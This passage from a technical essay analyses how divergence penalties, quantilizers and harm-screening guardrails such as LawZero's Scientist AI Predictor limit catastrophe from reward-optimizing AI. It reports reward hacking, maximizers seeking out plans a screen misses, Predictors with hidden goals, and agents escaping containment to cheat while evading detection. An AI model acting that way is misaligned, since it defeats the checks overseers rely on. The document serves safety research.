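| KL divergence of 2.30 | 22% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 0.3% |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% |

KL gives weak protection because it averages logarithms. If a rule makes a plan a million times more likely, each unit of probability on that plan adds a million to the chi-squared divergence but only 13.8 to the KL divergence. A KL budget of 2.30 nats would hold P(C) to one in ten thousand only if D(C) were around 10^-10,000. If D(C) were one in a million, designers would have to reduce the budget to about 0.0004 nats to get the same protection, which would leave the rule little room to do anything except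 imitate D.

These limits assume that designers know only the KL budget. The 0.1-quantilizer meets that budget and keeps P(C) to 0.001%. But someone who knows only that a training run ended 2.30 nats from D cannot rule out a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which connects KL to the density-ratio cap. Each has an order α. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. They prove that the rule with the highest average reward for a given budget samples plans in proportion to

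D(x) × (R(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for rewards above a threshold t, and never picks a plan below it. (If the budget is large enough, the best rule is D conditioned on getting the highest possible reward.)

This formula places reward-proportional sampling and quantilizing in one family. At α = 2 the exponent is 1, so the best rule weights D in proportion to reward above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent shrinks to zero, all plans above the threshold get the same weight, and the rule becomes a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the rule approaches the exponential weighting of KL-penalized training. D·R is therefore the best rule for limiting chi-squared divergence, and the quantilizer is the best rule for limiting the density ratio. Limiting the density ratio is better here because the aim is to limit P(C) when any plan might be catastrophic. Orders between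 α = 2 and the quantilizer give intermediate protection. With the budget again at the 0.1-quantilizer's level, the limit on P(C) is about 0.02% at α = 4 and 0.003% at α = 10.

### Comparing rules at similar usefulness

A rule can look safe because it barely improves on D, so a fair comparison has to consider average reward as well as risk. In the worked example:

| Rule | Average reward | Chance of catastrophe |
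|---|---|---|
| D itself | 1.4 | 0.0001% |
| D·R | 2.4 | 0.0007% |
| D·exp(R) | 4.4 | 0.13% |
| D·R³ | 4.7 | 0.0075% |
| D·(R − 1) | 5.0 | 0.002% |
| Quantilizer on D, q = 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.001% |

D·R is slightly safer than the quantilizer but earns less than half as much. A quantilizer with q = 0.28 matches D·R's average reward of 2.4 at about half the risk. At an average reward of 4.7, a quantilizer's risk is 0.0009%, compared with 0.0075% for D·R³. The exponential sampler reaches that reward at β = 1.19, with a risk of about 0.35%. By Taylor's proof, any rule that matches the quantilizer's reward must have a maximum density ratio at least as high as the quantilizer's. In this example the catastrophic plan has the highest reward, so it gets the largest ratio under every rule.

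The D·(R − 1) row shows how much the results depend on the reward's zero point. Ordinary plans earn 1, so subtracting 1 gives them zero probability. The sampler then earns as much as the quantilizer at only about twice the risk. This is the best rule for a chi-squared budget of about 9, and the 1 it subtracts is its threshold. But to choose the threshold, a designer has to know which rewards are ordinary under D, and choosing q requires much the same knowledge.

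The reward-weighted samplers do far worse if the catastrophic plan earns a reward of 10,000. The quantilizer's risk stays at 0.001%, but D·(R − 1) picks the catastrophe 2.4% of the time and D·R³ picks it more than 99.99% of the time. No value of β lets the exponential sampler substantially favor good plans while keeping the catastrophe unlikely. At β = 0.0014, it already picks the catastrophe more than half the time, although the odds of picking a good plan over an ordinary one have risen by less than 1%.

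When no plan's reward stands far above the rest, the gap is much smaller. For the billion plans whose rewards run evenly from 0 to 1 under D, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95 with a largest density ratio of 10. To reach the same average, a sampler that weights plans by a power of the reward needs R^18 and has a largest ratio of 19, while an exponential one needs β = 20 and has a largest ratio of 20. Either is at most about twice as risky as the quantilizer in the worst case. The general limit of 485 million for β = 20 is far too high here because many plans have rewards close to the maximum. So an anchored sampler can come close to a quantilizer if designers cap the reward at a level that many ordinary good plans reach.

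### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove theorems about extreme rewards, treating the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Theorem 1 is the earlier result that heavy-tailed rewards allow an arbitrarily high average at almost no KL divergence from D. Theorem 2 shows that if the reward has a light tail, a KL budget limits the average reward, which returns to its level under D as the budget shrinks to zero. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models that write one token at a time, because each new token changes the text in a predictable way and the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if utility has a light tail and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies very close to D have enormous proxy rewards but no more utility than D.

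The other three theorems assume that error and utility are independent. If both have light tails and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility of the best policy without limit (Theorem 4). Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a simpler rule that accepts only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. With light-tailed errors, true utility again rises without limit as the threshold rises. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, true utility falls back to its average under D, because a very high proxy reward usually comes from an extreme error combined with ordinary utility.

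A quantilizer accepts only outcomes above a threshold, so Theorem 5 applies to it too. If errors have heavy tails, a very small q yields no more utility than imitating D. The quantilizer's limit on P(C) still holds, but it grows as q shrinks, so designers would be accepting more risk for no benefit.

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, but an outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best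 one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was around e^-1340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead keep only the best output in every 600,000.

That is some reassurance about these two models, though the search covered only a small part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers also checked that the failure occurs when errors have heavy tails. They gave Pythia 1B a proxy reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and trained it with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically towards a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of the word, then text that consisted largely of it, while its proxy reward passed a billion. In a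 separate simulation, they picked the best of up to 65,536 random draws. True utility kept rising with more draws when errors were normally distributed, but with most of the heavy-tailed errors it peaked at around a hundred or a thousand draws and then declined.

They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name means that the policy ends up no better than D. Such a policy need not do any harm. In the proof of Theorem 1, the extreme outcomes become rarer as the threshold rises, so P(C) could be tiny. Whether the policy is dangerous depends on what those outcomes are, which the theorem does not specify.

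El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimization that stops helping (weak Goodhart) from optimization that hurts (strong Goodhart). If the true goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off as the proxy increases. If the error instead follows a power law, the goal rises at first, then falls back to where it began. They also construct a case in which the goal falls without limit. The error there has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, so a designer who checked the size of typical errors would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail is heavier when the goal is worse, so very high proxy scores come mostly from very bad outcomes.

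In that example, the dependence between error and goal matters more than how heavy the tail is overall. Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a similar conclusion from their exponential example, in which the goal falls to its minimum. A lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall faster there, because large errors go together with low values of the goal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption probably fails in practice. That failure might explain why earlier experiments found that too much optimization hurts, even though the open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails.

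El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be when a proxy's errors follow a power law. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, picking from less than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the figure is 14%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 1%, which by this rule is safe only if the correlation is at least about 0.99995. The rule concerns average value, however, and bell-curve errors allow much narrower selection.

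### Penalties on chi-squared and Rényi divergence

If KL penalizes large density ratios too weakly, one alternative is to penalize chi-squared divergence, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends. The paper assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under a base policy, which plays the role of D. In its traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. A system that maximizes average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving doesn't ensure that average speed is a good proxy when cars block the ramps.

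Their main theorem limits how badly such a system can do. With both gains in standard deviations under D,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose proxy rewards under D follow a bell curve and a rule picks from the top tenth. The proxy gain is then 1.75 and χ² is 9. If r is 0.9, true reward rises by at least 0.50 standard deviations. If r is below about 0.81, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement over D.

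Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that this guarantee is weaker than it could be. They calculate the worst true reward that fits the correlation and train the policy against it, which gives

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example with r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Across five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, so it could be arbitrarily bad there. Carey's theorem about plans that D never produces leads to the same conclusion.

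Both guarantees concern average reward, and both depend on the correct value of r, which a rare catastrophe can lower without anyone noticing. Suppose r appears to be 0.9, but one draw in a million from D does harm equal to 1,000 standard deviations of ordinary true reward. Including that harm doubles the variance of true reward and lowers the correlation to about 0.64. Neither formula guarantees a gain at that value.

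Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. Standard training compares the probabilities of actions at each step. They compare how often each policy visits each state, as Kosoy does for quantilizers, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to save money, pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each penalty (higher is better):

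| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Having a penalty matters far more than which penalty it is. The chi-squared penalty did better in four of the five environments, mostly by small margins. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which designers of a real system would not have.

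Zhang and colleagues compared the KL penalty with higher-order Rényi penalties when rewards have heavy tails. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a larger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs and order, which would not affect a quantilizer. Under the KL penalty, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed during training. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to find meaningless strings of tokens that a reward model overrates.

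These results fit the theory, but part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than its different shape. The researchers multiplied every penalty by the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL for the same two distributions. Their theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise when the Rényi divergence is bounded. This rules out the arbitrarily high proxy rewards in Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, but does not guarantee that true utility improves.

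### Penalties towards a learned imitator

Every limit so far is relative to D, which in practice is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that a system can be close to the imitator in KL divergence without being close to the people being imitated. In the earlier example, the trader who would never place a certain order has a KL divergence of only 0.001 from the imitator. But a system that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite divergence from the trader, because it sometimes places that order.

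The choice of measure also affects how much damage an imperfect imitator can do. In the earlier 20-bit example, the Bayesian imitator gives about a millionth of its weight to a modified model that starts maximizing reward after an unprecedented event. A system that always follows the modified model has a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats in total over its lifetime. Even with a limit of 2.30 nats, a system could follow the modified model about a fifth of the time, whereas a density-ratio cap of 10 would hold this to about one time in 100,000. A quantilizer with a moderate q is therefore much less exposed to small errors in the imitator than a KL-penalized system, although it has no protection against errors as large as q.

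Their experiment with Mixtral shows a system using its budget this way. The model playing the teacher used most of its 10 or 20 nats in its first few replies to switch to saying nothing, then stayed mostly silent, adding almost no further divergence. Lengthening the conversation on the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but silent replies became no less frequent, and with the 20-nat budget they became more frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a whole conversation. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. At low settings, the teacher's gains from a high-reward strategy far outweighed the penalty, and at high settings it never learned anything, so they built the budget into the network.

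They also find total variation distance worse than KL. Under a total variation budget, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. Unlike a limit on total variation, a finite KL divergence from D ensures that any outcome with zero probability under D keeps zero probability under the new policy.

Their remedy, an imitator that deliberately underestimates each action's probability, takes advantage of this. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers plausible, a system within some KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. But the remedy doesn't fix the weakness of KL itself. If demonstrators cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a budget of 2.30 nats still allows the system to cause one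 about 20% of the time.

### Correcting the reward as well

A penalty for leaving D does not improve the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection, describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, and recommends correcting the reward directly. It adds that some recent large training runs for language models succeed without a KL penalty. The optimal policy for such a run is a reward maximizer. Stopping training early may keep the model near its starting point, but designers still cannot state the density ratio in advance.

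*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests one such correction, which trains the reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise overestimate. The policy with a KL penalty won far more comparisons than the one without when both used an ordinary reward model, but the policy without a penalty did better with the pessimistic reward model. Win rates measure typical quality, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to outcomes that occur one time in a million.

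Designers who worry about such outcomes have no need to choose between the two protections. If no catastrophic plan earns more than δ, the sampler D·R satisfies

P(C) ≤ D(C) × δ / E_D[R]

In the worked example, lowering the catastrophic plan's reward from 10 to 0.001 cuts its probability from about seven in a million to less than one in a billion.

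## Screening sampled plans for harm

Designers who correct the reward use one score to measure both how useful and how harmful a plan is. They could instead measure harm separately. One program, the generator, proposes plans by any method, and another estimates the probability that each plan would cause harm. The system blocks any plan whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If the estimates are right and the threshold is one in ten thousand, no plan that passes has more than a one in ten thousand chance of causing harm. This holds however many catastrophic plans the generator proposes and however high their reward.

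*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the generator to a lower safety standard than the estimator. It compares the arrangement to proof systems, in which a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but fallible prover. The comparison is encouraging, but each step of a proof is either valid or not, whereas checking a trading plan requires forecasting its effect on the market.

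### The Scientist AI guardrail

Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the estimator is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for training it.

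Most text in the data records what somebody said, which may be false or self-serving. The designers would therefore rewrite "this trade is safe" as "an analyst wrote in March that this trade is safe", and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the trade is safe. The designers want the Predictor to explain what people write without imitating their goals.

The other requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer asked to forecast the World Cup, who could guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then losing on purpose. A Predictor trained on whether its published forecasts came true could learn to do the same. Its designers must therefore train it on a fixed dataset, and they can't choose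 between saved versions by how well each performed after release.

The formal definition uses relabelings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. For example, suppose a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the Predictor's forecasts influence which way it goes. Swapping up and down is one such relabeling. A Predictor that is itself invariant can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because the swap would turn 10 into −10. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets the definition.

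The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. During training, it answers questions of the form "if the system were to output q, how likely would Y be?" Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring these answers are accurate is an open problem.

The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an output with the chance if it withholds it. It blocks the output when

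log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user so would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. To screen plans, designers would ask about carrying out a plan instead of releasing an answer.

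This rule resembles a quantilizer's cap. If the estimates are right, with α = 2.3, releasing a plan can make a rare harm at most about ten times as likely as withholding it would. The baseline is doing nothing rather than a trusted distribution, and the 2026 paper assumes that doing nothing is safe. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a system that already runs a power grid.

### How much risk remains after screening

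Suppose the generator proposes a catastrophic plan with probability p. The screen misses a share m of catastrophic plans and passes a share a of the others. Of all proposals, a fraction mp are catastrophic plans that pass, and a fraction a(1 − p) are acceptable plans that pass. If the system keeps drawing until a plan passes, the chance that this plan is catastrophic is

mp / (mp + a(1 − p))

Screening therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by m/a. In the worked example with 1,000 catastrophic versions, the unanchored sampler has an 87.8% chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. A screen that misses 1% of catastrophic plans (m = 0.01) and passes all the others (a = 1) reduces this to 6.7%. To match the quantilizer's 0.001%, m would have to be about 1.4 in a million. To be 95% confident that m is that low, testers would need to see the screen catch more than two million catastrophic plans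 without a miss.

The table shows the risk after screening for three sources of plans:

| Source of plans | Before screening | m = 1%, a = 100% | m = 1%, a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored sampler, 1,000 catastrophic versions | 87.8% | 6.7% | 42% |
| Unanchored sampler, base case | 0.71% | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| Quantilizer on D, q = 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

With an imperfect screen, the generator's own safety still matters a great deal. The last column shows that false alarms matter too. When the screen rejects 90% of acceptable plans, catastrophic plans make up a larger share of those that pass, and the system keeps sampling until one does. If it gave up after one rejection instead, its chance of catastrophe would be mp, or 0.9% in the first row, whatever the false-alarm rate. But even with no false alarms, it would do nothing 87% of the time.

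### Why sampling suits an imperfect screen

The value of m depends on the generator as well as the screen, because it is an average over the catastrophic plans that the generator proposes. For the unanchored sampler,

m = (total reward of catastrophic plans that pass) / (total reward of all catastrophic plans)

In the example, each catastrophic version earns a reward of 10. If the screen misses ten of the thousand, their rewards total 100, compared with 1,395 for the acceptable plans. The sampler then picks a missed plan with probability 100/1,495, or about 6.7%.

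A maximizer, which picks the highest-scoring plan that passes the screen, does much worse. No acceptable plan earns more than 5, so it always picks one of the ten missed plans. If the screen misses only one plan in the thousand, the sampler's risk falls to 0.7%, but the maximizer's stays at 100%. The best reason to pair screening with sampling is that a sampler picks missed plans only in proportion to their share of the total reward among plans that pass, whereas a maximizer picks a missed plan whenever it has the highest score.

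The difference remains if designers train the generator to pass the screen. If they cut the reward of every blocked plan to almost nothing, the sampler's new target is nearly the same as drawing from the old one and discarding the plans that fail, so a perfectly trained sampler is no more dangerous than before. But training a maximizer this way teaches it to find whatever the screen misses. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection. Agents like these would try hard to find a screen's errors.

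### When errors sit among the high-reward plans

A reward-weighted average is reassuring only if the missed plans have ordinary rewards. Suppose the ten plans that the screen misses have rewards of 1,000 each. The screen still catches 99% of catastrophic plans, but the ones it misses have about half of the catastrophic plans' total reward, so m is about 50%. The risk after screening is 10,000/11,395, or 87.8%, the same as in the original example with no screen.

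Errors could easily fall this way, for example if developers train the reward and the screen on the same people's judgments. A plan that hides a market crash behind sound-looking reasoning might then look both profitable and safe. Testers who used randomly chosen catastrophic plans would measure a miss rate of 1% and overlook the problem. They would have to use plans from the sampler, in the proportions it draws them. Capping the reward at 10 would bring the risk back down to 6.7%.

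### Drawing many plans and keeping the best

Designers who have a screen will be tempted to draw many plans, discard the ones that fail and use the one with the highest reward. This brings maximization back. In the example with ten missed plans that earn 10 each, a missed plan beats every acceptable one, so the system avoids catastrophe only if no missed plan turns up at all. The chance of catastrophe with k passing draws is

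1 − (1 − 0.067)^k

which is 50% for ten draws and 99.9% for a hundred. Choosing at random among the passing plans would keep it at 6.7%. Raising the exponent β has a similar effect. At β = 4, a single passing draw is catastrophic 61% of the time.

Selection can also happen outside the system. A trading firm might ask for a hundred screened plans and carry out the most profitable, or a developer might keep whichever version of the generator has earned the most. Keeping the best of k draws can multiply the risk by up to k. A firm that picks from a hundred plans and wants a risk of at most one in ten thousand therefore needs a screened sampler with a risk of at most one in a million per plan.

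### A screen that errs on the side of caution

A maximizer would have nothing to exploit if the screen never underestimated harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimator with this property. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is true. Averaging their forecasts fails if the member with the true theory is in a minority. Taking the most pessimistic forecast is always safe, but a committee that includes every possible theory will have a member who predicts disaster from any action.

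The compromise is to consider only plausible theories. The estimator ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction θ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. If θ is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. Because this guarantee covers all actions at once, it holds even for actions chosen by a maximizer. But if the true theory has a prior of one in a million and designers want δ = 1%, θ must be below one in a hundred million, so the estimator keeps some very unlikely theories.

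In a simulated test of this guardrail, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the run. With θ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With θ near one, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.

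The experiments also included a guardrail that used the true probabilities. When it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, explosions were still common. A threshold that sounds cautious for one action can allow a high risk over a whole run, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

The guarantee requires exact posterior probabilities, which nobody can compute for theories of the whole world. A trained network would have to approximate them, and the agent proposing actions might have learned to find loopholes in the approximation. The researchers list how to rule this out as an open problem.

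### What the 2026 theorem proves

Training might also produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which would underestimate harm whenever doing so served those goals. The safety theorem in Bengio and colleagues (2026) limits the chance of this. In the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. These log-odds are calculated from the exact Bayesian posterior, given the training data.

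The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from that posterior. Let r be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. Let c be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ c × r

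This holds because the dangerous share of every band is at most c × r, and an average over bands can't exceed that. If r were one in a trillion and c were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The bound is therefore useful only if r and c really are small.

The argument for a small r is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The researchers imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could damage 100 healthy users, with 100 safety-critical replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is hard to believe, though. A Predictor that failed to recognize emotional dependence as harmful could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone. If 1% of Predictors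 had this flaw, r would be at least 1%. The researchers concede in the appendix that the estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors align with kinds of variation that the loss barely penalizes.

Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small c. If no training signal depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, training can favor dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something else it rewards. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that neither r nor c can be computed directly. They suggest that red teams search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that r is small, but finding none would not prove it.

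The wider safety case also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole deployment. Checking each release separately doesn't ensure this. If each of a thousand releases raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. The paper leaves choosing a method for budgeting risk across releases to future work.

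### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents that people build around the Predictor.

These exclusions matter a great deal for screening sampled plans. If one missed plan is enough for a catastrophe, an error caused by too little data can let that plan through, so the theorem puts no limit on m. A system that proposes plans, screens them with the Predictor and carries out the ones that pass is also an agent built around the Predictor. The theorem does give a reason to think that the screen's errors won't be part of a scheme, which is valuable because coordinated errors would be much harder to find by testing. But it gives little information about how common ordinary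 errors will be.

Critics had raised broader doubts about the 2025 version of the design in a forum discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues. One commenter argued that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, since a network that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. The commenter also expected the safeguard of asking hypothetical questions to fail if AI systems colluded. Another concern was that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers, so a superintelligent system might choose among them without anybody noticing.

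Another participant in the discussion replied that agency is a matter of degree. Training is most likely to create a dangerous agent when it rewards real-world outcomes over long periods, such as changes in a company's stock price, and least likely to when it uses the answers alone. This is a good reason to screen plans with the Predictor rather than a maximizer, though it shows only that the Predictor is less likely to be a dangerous agent.

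The 2026 paper partly answers the point about competing world models. Its training target is a single posterior, which gives every model a fixed weight, so a Predictor that reached the target would have no freedom in how the models are weighted. A real Predictor would only come close, which leaves some freedom. The researchers again rely on the rarity of dangerous Predictors to address this. They also concede that a network might contain knowledge that its stated probabilities don't reflect. Requiring it to state intermediate claims in plain language would expose some of this knowledge, but not anything that it can't express in words.

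According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero planned as of November 2026 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Until then, the miss rate of a working Scientist AI guardrail remains unknown.

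## What trained samplers and quantilizers have done

The limits on P(C) for quantilizers and samplers assume that a system follows its rule exactly. A trained network only approximates its rule, and its error can be far larger than the limit. Let P be the target distribution, P̂ the distribution the network really samples from, and δ the total variation distance between them, which limits the error for any set of plans. Then

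P̂(C) ≤ P(C) + δ

In the worked example with 1,000 plans, the 0.1-quantilizer on D picks the catastrophic plan 0.001% of the time. A network trained to copy this quantilizer with a δ of 1% could pick that plan 1.001% of the time, about a thousand times as often. The same inequality holds for a GFlowNet that approximates R(x)/Z or D(x)R(x).

This worst case requires nearly all of the surplus probability to go to catastrophic plans. If the network instead overstated the catastrophic plan's probability by 1% of its value, the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.001% to 0.00101%. A firm limit on the chance of catastrophe therefore requires a cap on the ratio P̂(x)/P(x) for every plan, but training usually reduces an average error.

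A quantilizer that picks among samples from D doesn't need a trained selection step, but it can still multiply errors in a learned D by 1/q. At q = 0.1, an error of 1% can become 10%.

### Carey's quantilizers

Carey trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019, each with a proxy reward that a maximizer could exploit:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations | What the maximizer learned |
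|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | −1 for every time step | 901 | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time before the episode ends, plus distance traveled | 3,835 | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

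(The separate counts for the two people who played Hopper add up to 3,735, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong.)

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded human attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy those attempts. Carey describes the method as using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey trained each quantilizer with five random seeds and compared it with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

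The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

These results don't match the theory closely. The guarantee on expected value applies only to Video Pinball, where the designers' unstated preferences can lower a score but never raise it. Yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper, where those preferences can raise it without limit. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not even reliably raise the proxy reward, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the selected games. Too little data may be one reason. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 attempts at Hopper, nine at Mountain Car and only four games of pinball.

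Carey warns that the guarantee covers the exact rule and not a trained approximation. The two differed on Hopper, the task where the trained quantilizer had its clearest success. The human players could push each of the hopper's three joints fully one way, fully the other way or not at all. The network predicted the players' choice at each joint and then applied the average of its prediction, which would usually be a partial push. No demonstrator could make a partial push, so such actions have zero probability under D. The cap of 1/q therefore does not hold for them, and the trained system was not strictly a quantilizer on this task.

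The experiments support the idea that copying the better demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy. They don't test the limit on P(C), because Carey measured average performance and did not count rare failures.

### Proportional sampling in language models

Proportional samplers have had more recent tests, usually starting from a pretrained model. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a version of trajectory balance to train language models to solve math and programming problems. They first describe an unanchored sampler, with a target proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward for an answer. Before training, however, they multiply the target by the probability that the original model gives the answer, which gives the anchored sampler D(x)exp(βR(x)) with the original model as D.

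The anchor is looser than this formula suggests. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15 and rescale the rewards within each group of eight answers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, and four of the eight are right, the rescaled rewards are about +1 and −1. A right answer then gets about e^30, or ten trillion, times the weight of a wrong one. This is almost the same as conditioning the original model on success, so on a problem the original model solves half the time, no answer becomes more than twice as likely.

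But long answers made training unstable, so the researchers divided each answer's log-probability by its length, under both the new model and the original one. If training fits this formula perfectly, then for answers to the same problem with the same reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities is proportional to length. Suppose a right answer of 1,000 tokens becomes twice as likely as under the original model. A right answer of 8,000 tokens to the same problem then becomes 2^8, or 256, times as likely. The original model is still part of the training target, but the limit it places on the new model weakens exponentially as answers get longer.

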